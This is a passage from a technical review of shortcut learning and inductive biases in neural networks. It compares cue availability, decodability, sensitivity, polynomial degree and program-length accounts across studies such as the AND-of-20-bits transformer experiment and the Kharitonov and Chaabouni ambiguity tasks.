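In Pair 2, presenting the table's bits at a higher amplitude makes the table easier to decode but leaves its rule unchanged. A researcher can design a whole experiment this way, keeping both rules fixed and varying only how strongly or directly the input carries each cue. If the network's preference then shifts, the form of the rules can't explain the shift.

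*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* is the most thorough experiment of this kind.

### Two cues with adjustable strength

Each example in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* starts as two hidden numbers, z_s for the "shortcut" cue and z_c for the "core" cue. The shortcut is easier to extract and usually less predictive. The rule for both cues is to answer +1 if the number is positive and −1 if it is negative.

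For an example of class y (+1 or −1), the researchers draw each number from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1. Within a class, the two numbers have a covariance of 0.6. The mean determines the cue's predictivity ρ:

μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 requires 1.04.

The network does not receive the hidden numbers. Its input is a list of 100 numbers:

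x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications. Raising α_s makes the shortcut take up more of the input, as if it had a wider range or appeared in more copies. Only the ratio α_s/α_c matters.

The other method is nesting, in which the researchers pass a cue through a random network before adding it to the input. The more layers that network has, the harder the cue is to recover.

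The training set had 3,200 examples, and the validation set had another 1,000. The core cue's predictivity was always 0.9, and the shortcut's ranged from just above 0.5 to 0.9. The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Most results are averages over ten runs.

### Reliance and shortcut bias

To see which cue a network uses, the researchers test it on 900 probes, which combine 30 evenly spaced values of z_s with 30 of z_c. The two cues disagree on half of the probes, so those form a conflict test set. The reliance score is:

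reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of probes and ŷ is the network's answer, coded as 0 or 1. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core cue scores −1. If the network gives each answer equally often, reliance is twice the difference between the share of probes on which it agrees with the shortcut and the share on which it agrees with the core cue.

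Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because it carries information about the label. The researchers therefore subtract the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A network with a positive bias relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still rely more on the core cue. Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core cue 0.9. The optimal weights are then proportional to 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27 for the shortcut and 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66 for the core cue. On the probes, which extend to three times each mean, this classifier agrees with the shortcut about 58% of the time and with the core cue about 92% of the time. Its reliance is 2 × (0.58 − 0.92), or about −0.67. A network therefore favours the shortcut over the core cue only if its bias exceeds 0.67.

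The paper's example network had a bias of 0.53. If its cues were equally predictive, the optimal reliance was 0, so the network clearly favoured the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, its reliance would have been about −0.14, a slight lean toward the core cue.

### What amplification did

When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured that cue even when it was less predictive than the other.

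The bias also depended on the network's depth and activation function. With the shortcut amplified 64 times and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. With the shortcut amplified 32 times and the cues equally predictive, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear networks, which were nearly unbiased. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

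The linear result shows that the data do not force a network to follow the amplified cue. If one part of the input is 64 times larger, a network can compensate by making the corresponding weight 64 times smaller, and the linear networks came close to doing this.

In the nesting experiment, both cues had the same amplification, and networks preferred the less deeply nested one. These results are averages over only three runs.

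### The neural tangent kernel account

The paper also explains the difference between linear and ReLU networks mathematically. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity function, called the network's neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another.

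The proof concerns how much the learned function changes when one cue is rescaled slightly. For a linear network, this change is the same for both cues, whatever their amplifications. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the function is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product α × μ. If the cues are equally predictive, that is always the amplified one. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core cue's is 0.9, the shortcut has the larger product once its amplification is more than 1.28 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.24 times the core cue's.

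This threshold is not a reliable forecast for real networks, because the proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples of each class lie close together. The cues also do not differ until the ninth derivative of the measure of change. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size.

### Which measures amplification changes

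Amplification does not change the form of the rule, since each cue is still the sign of a weighted sum. Both cues are therefore linearly separable, but they differ on some other measures.

| Measure | Amplifying a cue | Nesting a cue more deeply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | No change | Can be lost |
| Decodability | Easier | Harder |
| Description length | No change if the language names the cue's direction | Longer, since the rule must undo the random layers |
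| Sensitivity to changes of a fixed size | Lower | Unclear |

These entries are inferences from the formulas, because the researchers did not score their cues on the four measures. They also did not probe untrained networks, so even the effect on decodability is an assumption, though a safe one. When equally predictive cues differ in amplification by a factor of 64, the core cue makes up only 1/4,097 of the input's average squared length.

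The main problem is that amplifying a cue makes it much less sensitive as well as easier to decode. With a predictivity of 0.9, the average distance of z from zero is about 1.38. If α_c is 1 and α_s is 64, the input has to move an average of 1.38 units to reverse the core cue, but 64 × 1.38 ≈ 88 units to reverse the shortcut. A preference for the amplified shortcut therefore supports the decodability and sensitivity explanations equally.

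This also affects the pairs on strings of bits. In the pair that compares the majority of three with XOR at amplitude 4, the majority is less sensitive if the researcher counts flipped bits. But flipping a majority bit takes a change of 2 in the input, and flipping an XOR bit takes a change of 8. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 would flip about 16% of the majority bits and 0.003% of the XOR bits, making XOR the less sensitive cue. The sensitivity account would then differ from the decodability account only on Pair 1, and the researcher could confuse the two because of a single stray result. The researcher should choose between bit flips and fixed-size changes before training.

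The two cues have equal description length only if the description language has names for the directions w_s and w_c. If the code must state 100 weights instead, the core cue takes more bits to describe. Random errors in those weights add some of the shortcut's signal to the readout, and at an amplification of 64 the errors must be about 64 times smaller to keep that added signal below the core cue's own. This requires about log2 64 = 6 extra bits per weight, or 600 bits in total.

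Nesting separates the measures less well because it changes the rule the network has to compute. "Is z positive?" remains a short question about the hidden number, but the network has to answer it from the input. With one tanh step, each input coordinate still moves in only one direction as z increases, so a weighted sum is enough to read the cue. After several random layers, a coordinate can rise and fall repeatedly, and a weighted sum may no longer work.

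### Larger objects and altered backgrounds

The same paper tested amplification in images by changing an object's size. Each image was 224 by 224 pixels and contained a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's colour was the shortcut cue, and the square's colour was the core cue. The base size was 400 pixels, and the circle was one to five times that size. When the cues were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, became more biased toward the shortcut as the circle's size increased. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased toward the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core cue.

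A third rule, adding up all the pixel values, could produce much of this result. Suppose colour varies in proportion to the hidden number, the background adds a constant, and the circle is four times as large as the square. The sum then depends on 4z_s + z_c. With equally predictive cues, the sign of that expression matches the circle's cue on about 94% of the probes and the square's on about 56%, so the reliance is 2 × (0.94 − 0.56), or about 0.75. A network that only added up colour would therefore appear to rely more on the circle, even if it could not distinguish the two shapes. Changing the size changes how well a linear rule can match each cue, whereas amplification in the original experiment did not.

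The researchers also used Waterbirds, a set of images that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. ResNet-18 relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. It relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, blurred the background or added noise to it. But some of these changes may also remove information. If so much of the background is missing that nobody could tell land from water, its predictivity has fallen along with its availability.

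Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, instead added noise to whole images of handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut to the label. The noise increased the networks' bias toward colour. Colour covers the whole digit, so averaging over many pixels removes most of the noise, while telling a 3 from an 8 depends on fewer pixels. The result fits decodability and insensitivity equally well. Smaller training batches (fewer examples per training step) reduced the bias. The cues and images were the same for every batch size, so no score computed before training can explain this difference by itself.

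### Stronger and weaker textures

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* varied how reliable and how visible a texture was. The researchers laid one of ten textures over each photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They passed the resulting images through seven fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The table gives the classifiers' answers on conflict images.

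| Texture strength | Follows object (texture at chance in training) | Follows object (texture always right in training) | Follows texture (texture always right in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70.4% | 28.2% | 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 15.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 56.9% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.0% | 7.8% | 90.3% |

When the texture was always right in training, strengthening it from 0.15 to 0.50 raised the share of answers that followed it by 30 percentage points, even though the rule linking textures to classes stayed the same. But a stronger texture also hides more of the object. When the texture did not help predict the label, strengthening it lowered accuracy on the object by about 18 points. Strengthening the texture therefore also weakened the object cue, and the experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the 30-point rise.

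Most of the study concerns predictivity. At a texture strength of 0.35, classifiers trained with a texture that predicted the label only at chance followed the object on 56.9% of conflict images, compared with 44.9% for classifiers trained with a texture that was right 75% of the time. The researchers also trained whole networks, first with an unreliable texture and then with a perfectly predictive one. The first stage gave the networks some early protection against relying on the texture, but a single pass through the second training set removed most of it, and by 48 passes every network followed the texture completely.

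A similar test compared ten fixed representations using handwritten digits drawn in textures. Texture was easy to decode from all ten, but shape was easier to decode from some than from others. Accuracy on conflict images tracked how well a linear classifier could decode shape. The researchers call this decodability the strongest predictor at the level of representations.

This link is weaker evidence for decodability than it looks, because the experimental setup partly guarantees it. The researchers report it for the condition in which texture matched the label only 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. A classifier trained in that condition has little to learn except shape. It is also a linear classifier on a fixed representation, so its accuracy comes close to measuring how decodable shape is. A stronger test would measure the decodability of shape separately and use it to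 predict what happens when both cues predict the label perfectly.

### A score taken from the network's own kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, made availability into a number that researchers can compute for real images. Let g be the list of a cue's values on a set of inputs, coded as −1 and +1, and let K be the table of kernel similarities between those inputs. Availability is:

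A = gᵀKg ÷ (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

where gᵀKg adds up the similarities of all pairs with the same cue value and subtracts those of pairs with different values. ‖g‖² is the number of inputs, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in K. A cue scores highly if training on one input mostly affects other inputs with the same cue value.

For the two small cues scored earlier, if only the output weights of the very wide layer are trained, availability in this sense is the strength s divided by ‖K‖. Since ‖K‖ is 2.19, availability is 1 ÷ 2.19 = 0.46 for bit 1 and 0.363 ÷ 2.19 = 0.17 for XOR. Before training, availability is therefore closely related to decodability.

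Lim and colleagues added a patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits and found that enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised its availability, which agrees with the experiments on object size. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they found that shortcuts had higher availability than the true labels. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the trained networks' predictions, so the labels were certain to match the networks' behaviour. Some differences were also small, such as the one on Waterbirds with the usual cross-entropy loss, which averaged 0.015 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.045.

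Lim and colleagues also found that a shortcut's availability rose with its correlation with the true label. Availability is supposed to be separate from predictivity, so this is a serious complication. A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose the input has two bits, coded as −1 and +1, and the kernel is the plain product of inputs. If the correlation between the bits is c, the availability of either one is:

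A = √((1 + c²)/2)

A is 0.71 when the bits are independent. If one bit is the label and the other predicts it 95% of the time, c is 0.9 and A rises to 0.95. The input encodes each bit exactly as before, but inputs that share one bit now usually share the other, which makes them more similar. As with the other scores, using data in which the cues vary independently avoids this problem.

The most useful result for separating the measures comes from pictures of dogs and cats in which colour usually matched the animal. In a ResNet-18 with random starting weights, the colour shortcut had higher availability than the true label, and the trained network depended more on the shortcut. In a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the true label had higher availability, and the network depended more on the label. The pictures and rules were the same in both cases, so the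 cues' separability, program length and sensitivity in the raw input cannot explain the reversal, but decodability can. However, ImageNet includes dogs and cats, so the result may show only that networks use what they have already learned.

Availability also failed in one case to predict which cue a network would follow. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the Waterbirds images and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The background had lower availability than the true label, but the trained network's predictions matched the background more closely. Most of the training birds were land birds, and the network initially classified every image as a land bird. The true label matched those initial predictions more closely than the background did, which raised the true label's availability.

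### Relative extractability in language models

Language models can also be used to study readability, because earlier training has made some properties of a sentence much easier to extract than others. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether ease of extraction predicts which cue a model uses after further training on a narrow task, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*.

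In their design, a target cue always gives the right label. A spurious cue accompanies it, but can also appear alone in examples with the opposite label. The more of these spurious-only examples the training set contains, the more evidence it provides against the spurious cue. The researchers measured how easily a model could learn each cue with the prequential code, and defined relative extractability as:

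relative extractability = code length of the spurious cue ÷ code length of the target cue

A high value means that the target is comparatively easy to extract.

The first experiment used a small network that read lists of ten numbers. The spurious cue was whether the list contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, the relative extractability was about 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were spurious-only. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network failed even with many such examples. This comparison changes both extractability and the rule itself, since matching two numbers is more complex than spotting one. Some of the code lengths are also too long to be meaningful. The matching rule took about 398,000 bits, although sending 200,000 labels uncompressed would take only 200,000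 bits. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks.

The main experiment by Lovering and colleagues used 20 pairs of cues in English sentences. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious cue was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of spurious-only examples at which a model learned the target almost perfectly. Models needed a smaller share when the target was more extractable, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, two pretrained language models. Average test scores were also higher for more extractable targets, with correlations of 0.79 for BERT and 0.57 for T5. When the target was more extractable than the spurious cue, models learned it even if the training set contained no spurious-only examples. Such a training set is ambiguous, so this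 case is a competing-cue experiment.

These correlations do not separate decodability from description length. Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's weights change while computing the code, so their score is a prequential code length for the model under test, not a measure of how easily the cue can be read from its fixed internal activity. The score therefore has the circularity described earlier. The pairs also differ in their rules. For example, the presence of the word "no" is a simpler cue than subject–verb agreement on several measures at once.

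Lovering and colleagues say that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a cue, and suggest a way to test whether it does. Before the main task, the researcher would train the model on a different task that makes the target easier to extract, keeping the rule and the input the same, as in the comparison of dogs and cats. The researcher should measure extractability between the two tasks, because a model's final state can be misleading. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses a similar code-length score and reports that training methods meant to stop language models from relying on shortcuts made those shortcuts easier to extract.

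## Experiments that set description length against other measures

A few experiments use rules that description length and a rival measure rank in opposite orders, unlike the study by Lovering and colleagues. The cleanest one compares a rule that has a short program with a rule that has a low polynomial degree.

### The AND of 20 bits

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 20-bit strings. The label was the AND of all 20 bits, which is 1 only if every bit is 1. Half of the training strings were all 1s, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The last five bits were therefore always 1, so the AND of the first 15 bits fit the training data as well as the AND of all 20.

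In the test, half the strings were again all 1s, but the others had their single 0 among the last five bits. The transformer scored 100%, whereas a network that ignored those five bits would answer 1 every time and score 50%.

On this task, the minimum-degree account of Abbe and colleagues, in which a network learns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits its training data, gives the wrong prediction. This does not refute the account, because they claim it only for certain types of network and for labels that depend on a few of the bits, whereas this label depends on all 20. Only 16 different strings appear in training, and a polynomial of degree 1 fits them all:

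x1 + x2 + … + x15 − 14

The minimum-degree polynomial equals 1 when all 15 bits are 1, and 0 when one of them is 0. It does not depend on the last five bits, which stay constant in training. Zhou and colleagues proved that the minimum-degree polynomial never depends on such a bit, because dropping it reduces the weight on higher-degree terms and leaves every training answer unchanged.

Their own explanation uses description length in RASP-L, a language designed for transformers that restricts an earlier one called RASP. A RASP program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length. It can apply one calculation to every position separately, and it can imitate attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. To imitate attention, each position selects earlier positions that meet some condition and averages their values. Programs cannot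 use loops or branches because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also limits numbers to small integers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot add positions or halve them. Each line needs at most one transformer layer.

The AND of all 20 bits takes one line of RASP-L, which outputs 0 if there is a 0 anywhere earlier in the string and 1 otherwise. A program for the AND of the first 15 bits is longer because it must also exclude the last five positions from the search.

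Zhou and colleagues state that the result does not hold for fully connected networks. This may be because the two types of network use their weights differently. In a fully connected network, each bit has its own weights, and a bit that is always 1 acts like a constant. Abbe and colleagues show that in a linear network, the weights on such a bit receive exactly the same updates as the first layer's constant term. If all the weights start small, the last layer's constant term supplies the necessary offset first, and the weights on the frozen bit hardly change. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so learning to detect a 0 at position 3 can also help it detect one at position 18.

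A score that depends only on the rule cannot explain this difference between the two types of network.

### What the AND result leaves open

The result is evidence against polynomial degree as a general guide to what transformers learn, but the remaining measures do not all favour the same rule. All the scores except the RASP-L comparison were calculated for this plan.

| Score | AND of the first 15 | AND of all 20 | Simpler rule |
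|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Polynomial degree | 15 | 20 | First 15 |
| Program length with AND, OR and NOT | 131 bits | 176 bits | First 15 |
| Bits needed to say which positions count | 13.9 | 0 | All 20 |
| RASP-L program | Longer | One line | All 20 |
| Average sensitivity, all strings equally likely | 0.0009 | 0.00004 | All 20 |
| Average sensitivity, training strings | 8 | 10.5 | First 15 |

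On the all-1s string, flipping any bit that the rule uses changes the rule's answer. On a string with one 0 among those bits, only flipping that 0 changes the answer. If all strings are equally likely, the average sensitivity is (15 + 15) ÷ 2^15 = 0.0009 for the 15-bit rule and (20 + 20) ÷ 2^20 = 0.00004 for the 20-bit rule. Low sensitivity therefore predicts the transformer's choice as well as the RASP-L program does.

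The ranking reverses when sensitivity is averaged over the training strings. Half of them are all 1s and half have one 0 among the first 15 bits, so the two rules' average sensitivities are ½ × 15 + ½ × 1 = 8 and ½ × 20 + ½ × 1 = 10.5. The difference comes entirely from flips of the last five bits, which produce strings that never occur in training. If only flips between training strings count, both rules average 8. To use this experiment as evidence against low sensitivity, a researcher has to say in advance which strings the average covers.

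Description length has a similar problem. In the language used earlier, with a name for each of 20 bits plus AND, OR and NOT, the 15-bit rule takes 29 symbols and the 20-bit rule takes 39, so the transformer followed the rule with the longer program. The 20-bit rule becomes shorter only if the language can refer to all the bits at once. The experiment therefore supports program length in RASP-L, but not in every reasonable language.

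A third rule, parity ("answer 1 if the number of 0s is even"), also gives the right label on every training and test string, because none of them has more than one 0. It is the most sensitive rule possible. Transformers have great difficulty learning parity, so this one is unlikely to have learned it, but testing it on strings with two 0s would show whether it had.

Abbe and colleagues replied in the extended version of their paper that results like this one are "boundary cases", in which every bit affects the label. They trained networks on the parity of four bits with one bit frozen. When the strings had only those four bits, the transformer nearly learned the full parity. With a few irrelevant bits added, it moved quickly toward the lower-degree rule, which ignores the frozen bit.

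Irrelevant bits would also change the RASP-L prediction for the AND task. If they are random, many are 0, so the one-line program "look for a 0 anywhere" no longer fits the training data. With that program ruled out, a shift to the 15-bit rule would be weak evidence against program length. A better test would write the irrelevant bits in other symbols, such as *a* and *b*. The one-line program would still work however many irrelevant symbols the string contained, and the minimum-degree rule would still ignore the frozen bits.

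The type of attention may also matter. Zhou and colleagues used a transformer with causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, while most of Abbe and colleagues' experiments used attention in both directions. Abbe and colleagues also tested causal attention without position signals. The task was the parity of two bits in a string of 16, with one of the two frozen at 1, and they measured how much weight the network put on the product of the two. The preference for low degree weakened in some placements of the bits. The weight on the product was 0.55 when the relevant bits were the first two and the first was frozen, and 0.47 when they were the last two and the last was frozen. It was at most 0.15 in the other six placements. With the position signals restored, as in Zhou and colleagues' transformer, the highest weight was 0.17.

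### Cases in which the lower degree won

Abbe and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect low degree in at least one kind of network, where the hidden units have fixed random weights and training sets only the output weights. Among the solutions that fit the data, training finds the one with the smallest weights. Random units respond only weakly to products of many bits. For a term with k bits to keep a fixed coefficient as the string length d grows, the sum of the squared output weights must grow at least as fast as d^k. A lower-degree polynomial that fits the same data therefore needs much smaller weights.

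They then tested encoder transformers, which have attention in both directions, on strings of 15 bits coded as −1 and +1. In two of their three main tests, the lower-degree rule is also the longer one, although they did not design the tests to separate degree from description length.

In the simpler of these tests, the target was the product x0x1, and the training data left out every string in which x0 and x1 were both −1. On the remaining strings, x0 + x1 − 1 equals the product. The transformer learned this sum, although it takes five symbols in ordinary arithmetic notation and the product takes three, counting each variable, number and operator.

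The other target was the sum of the products of every three neighbouring bits, with the string treated as a circle. It has 15 terms but is easy to state, because all of them follow the same pattern. The training data left out strings in which the first three bits were all −1. That allows a polynomial to replace the single term x0x1x2 with seven terms:

x0x1 + x1x2 + x2x0 − x0 − x1 − x2 + 1

The result puts less weight on degree-3 terms, but its description is longer because it breaks the pattern. The transformer again learned something very close to the lower-degree version. This is good evidence against description length in an ordinary mathematical language. It is unclear whether it also counts against RASP-L, since Zhou and colleagues say that RASP-L is poorly suited to numerical calculations.

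### Inputs with more than two values

The preference for low degree does not always survive when the inputs can take a third value. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer on the product x1x2, with inputs of −1, 0 or 1. In every training example, at least one of the two numbers was 1. The linear rule x1 + x2 − 1 fits all such examples, but the transformer's final coefficients were close to those of a polynomial of degree 4:

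½(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²)

On these inputs, this polynomial always equals the smaller of the two numbers, which is a much simpler description. The values on the unseen inputs, calculated for this plan, show this pattern.

| Unseen inputs | Product | Linear rule | Degree-4 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

When one of the numbers is 1, the smaller of the two is the other number, so "take the minimum" fits the training data. In a language with a word for the minimum, such as RASP-L, this rule takes three symbols, while the linear rule takes five. The minimum is also less sensitive, because moving one input up or down by 1 changes it in only half of the cases but always changes the linear rule's value. Description length and low sensitivity both fit this result, while degree does not.

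Neither description length nor sensitivity explains the earlier result with two-valued inputs. There too, the minimum of the two numbers fits every training example and is both shorter to state and less sensitive than x0 + x1 − 1, yet transformers learned the linear rule. One difference is that Abbe and colleagues used a lower learning rate (a smaller adjustment of the weights at each step) and stopped training when the loss was low enough. When Pushkin and colleagues tried that learning rate on three-valued inputs, the coefficients had still not settled after six million steps, though the product x1x2 seemed likely to end up with the largest coefficient.

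Their transformer did learn the lowest-degree function in a simpler case, where the label was always 1 and one input was frozen at 1. It learned a constant and ignored the frozen input. Networks with fixed random hidden weights often failed this test. With a squared activation function, one of them learned roughly 0.62 + 0.37x1, although a constant would have been enough. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, the network came very close to the constant. Changing the activation function altered the preference on the same data, as it did with the digits and photographs in MNIST-CIFAR.

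### Program length and longer strings

Zhou and colleagues ran the AND experiment as a side test in a study of length generalization, which is whether a network trained on short inputs gives correct answers on longer ones. This is also a kind of competition between rules, because many rules fit the short inputs but only some work on long ones. They conjectured that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the short inputs, so it should handle longer inputs if that program does.

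Models generalized well to longer inputs on four tasks with short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. They did badly on three tasks without short programs: addition, parity, and copying a string that uses only two distinct symbols. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training.

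Comparing copying with and without repeated symbols helps to separate sensitivity from program length. Copying a string means outputting its symbols in order, so each correct output depends on a single symbol of the original, whether or not symbols repeat. Sensitivity therefore gives no reason to expect a difference between the two tasks, but program length does. If no symbol repeats, a one-line program can find the last symbol copied and output the one after it. If symbols repeat, the program has to keep track of exact positions, which RASP-L does not allow.

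Zhou and colleagues also changed the format of some tasks to shorten or lengthen the program. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far end, so they had the transformer write the answer backwards and added markers to help it match up digits. Most runs trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through every digit. With the same markers but the usual digit order, no run could do this. For parity, they had the transformer write down a running tally, and all runs trained on strings of up to 40 bits then solved strings of 50. On the most-frequent-symbol task, extra written steps that needed a longer RASP-L program made the results worse.

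These interventions are better evidence than the original list of easy and hard tasks, because the researchers predicted the direction of each change. They are still not a clean test of description length, because the running tally also reduces sensitivity. Each step depends only on the previous tally and one new bit, rather than on every bit of the string.

The choice of language is another weakness. The "L" in RASP-L stands for "learnable", and Zhou and colleagues left out operations that they expected would be hard for transformers to learn. If researchers design a language around what a network learns easily, program length in that language will partly measure how easily the network learns. This circularity resembles the problem with code lengths, and fixing the language before choosing the tasks would reduce it.

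Zhou and colleagues also expect that finding the shortest RASP-L program for a task is usually intractable. Later theoretical work uses C-RASP, a more formal relative of RASP-L. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalization its authors know. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies an ideal learner that always picks the least complex program that fits. For the simplest class of C-RASP programs, it proves that this learner finds the right rule after seeing every string up to a length of order T², where T is the precision of the numbers in the program. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable limit of this kind exists for C-RASP programs in general, so a researcher cannot always work out how long the training strings must be to rule out every simpler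 third rule.

### Four tasks with almost no data

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, took ambiguity to an extreme by training networks on very few examples, in two of their four tasks on just a single pair of strings. All the networks read one sequence and wrote another. They were LSTMs, with or without attention, convolutional networks (CNNs) and transformers. Each task had two or three candidate rules:

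- **Count or memorise.** The network sees one example, in which *l* copies of the symbol *a* become *l* copies of *b*. For a new input it can write as many *b*s as there are *a*s, or always write *l* of them.
- **Add or multiply.** The network sees *l* copies of *a* become 2*l* copies of *b*. It can add *l* to the length of a new input, double that length, or always write 2*l* symbols.
- **Hierarchical or linear.** Four examples have the form *aaaabaaaa* → *b*. The output can be the middle symbol (the hierarchical rule) or the fifth symbol (the linear rule).
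- **Compose or memorise.** The network learns a translation for each of 40 symbols, and sees some of them preceded by a word meaning "three times". For the remaining symbols, it can repeat the translation three times or ignore the word.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each network 100 times and measured the share of runs in which every test answer matched a given rule. The table gives these shares for the longest training example in the counting task (40 symbols) and the largest number of "three times" examples (36).

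| Network | Count or memorise | Hierarchical or linear | Compose or memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | Counts, 100% | Hierarchical, 5% | Neither |
| LSTM with attention | Counts, 99% | Hierarchical, 30% | Neither |
| CNN | Memorises, 98% | Linear, 100% | Composes, 75% |
| Transformer | Memorises, 97% | Hierarchical, 69% | Memorises, 82% |

CNNs and transformers generalised by opposite rules in two of the three tasks. The hierarchical and linear rules both copy exactly one input symbol, so they have the same sensitivity at any given length. "The middle symbol" and "the fifth symbol" differ in program length, but in any fixed language the same rule is shorter for every network. So neither measure can explain why the CNNs and transformers differed. Decodability might, but Kharitonov and Chaabouni did not probe untrained networks.

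#### From adding to multiplying

In the add-or-multiply task, the LSTMs' preference changed with the length of the single training example. The results below are for the LSTM without attention, with code lengths in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Length of the input | Runs that add | Runs that double | Code length: add | Code length: double | Code length: memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0% | 17.1 | 50.8 | 18.6 |
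| 10 | 95% | 1% | 0.7 | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| 15 | 7% | 65% | 19.2 | 4.7 | 43.7 |
| 20 | 0% | 94% | 25.4 | 0.3 | 57.3 |

Program length does not easily explain this switch. Doubling takes the same number of bits to state whatever the example, but the adding rule must include the number to add, which takes about log2 10 = 3.3 bits for an input of 10 and log2 20 = 4.3 bits for an input of 20. This one-bit change is in the right direction, but it could produce the switch only in a language where the lengths of the two rules differ by less than one bit for an input of 10. Sensitivity explains the switch even less well, because its ranking of the rules is the same at every length: one more input symbol adds two output symbols under doubling, one under adding and none under memorising. With the longest example, the LSTMs followed doubling, the most sensitive of the three rules.

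The change was even more gradual in a version with tripling. After training on an input of length 5, about half of the LSTMs without attention produced outputs whose length was the new input's length plus 10. With a training input of length 10, 92% produced outputs of twice the new length plus 10. With one of length 20, 78% produced outputs of three times the new length. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that LSTMs avoid adding large numbers and multiply instead. The transformers and CNNs memorised at every training length.

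#### What the code lengths measure

In almost every setting, the networks favoured the rule with the shorter code. Kharitonov and Chaabouni take this as support for the idea that learners prefer the simplest explanation. However, their code differs from a code for each cue learned alone, because they first train the network on the ambiguous examples and then measure how many nats it needs for further examples labelled by each rule. If they sent all those further examples in one block, the code length would be the trained network's loss on each rule's answers. Their code length is mostly a finer measurement of the network's preference, so the two should be expected to agree.

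Description length is useful as a finer measurement. With only six "three times" examples, no run of any network matched either rule perfectly, but the code lengths still showed a clear preference. For the CNNs, memorising took 30 nats and composing took 132.

When Kharitonov and Chaabouni changed the size of the networks, the preferences reversed in only 3 of 136 settings. In one of these, transformers in the compose-or-memorise task came to favour composing when each symbol had a longer internal code. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, mattered more. Without it, LSTMs lost their preference for counting in the counting task and for the hierarchical rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni believe this explains why an earlier study, which used little dropout, found that LSTMs follow the linear rule.

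#### Scoring the grammar instead of the network

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) scores rules using two grammars written by the researchers, rather than the network itself. Both grammars generate sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. One follows the hierarchical rule, and the other, a simpler type of grammar that builds sentences from left to right, follows the linear rule. Each produced 18 types of sentence, and the 12 types they shared formed the ambiguous training set. A larger version had 180 types per grammar, with 120 in common. The researchers report evidence that transformers follow the rule whose grammar is the simpler explanation of the shared sentences.

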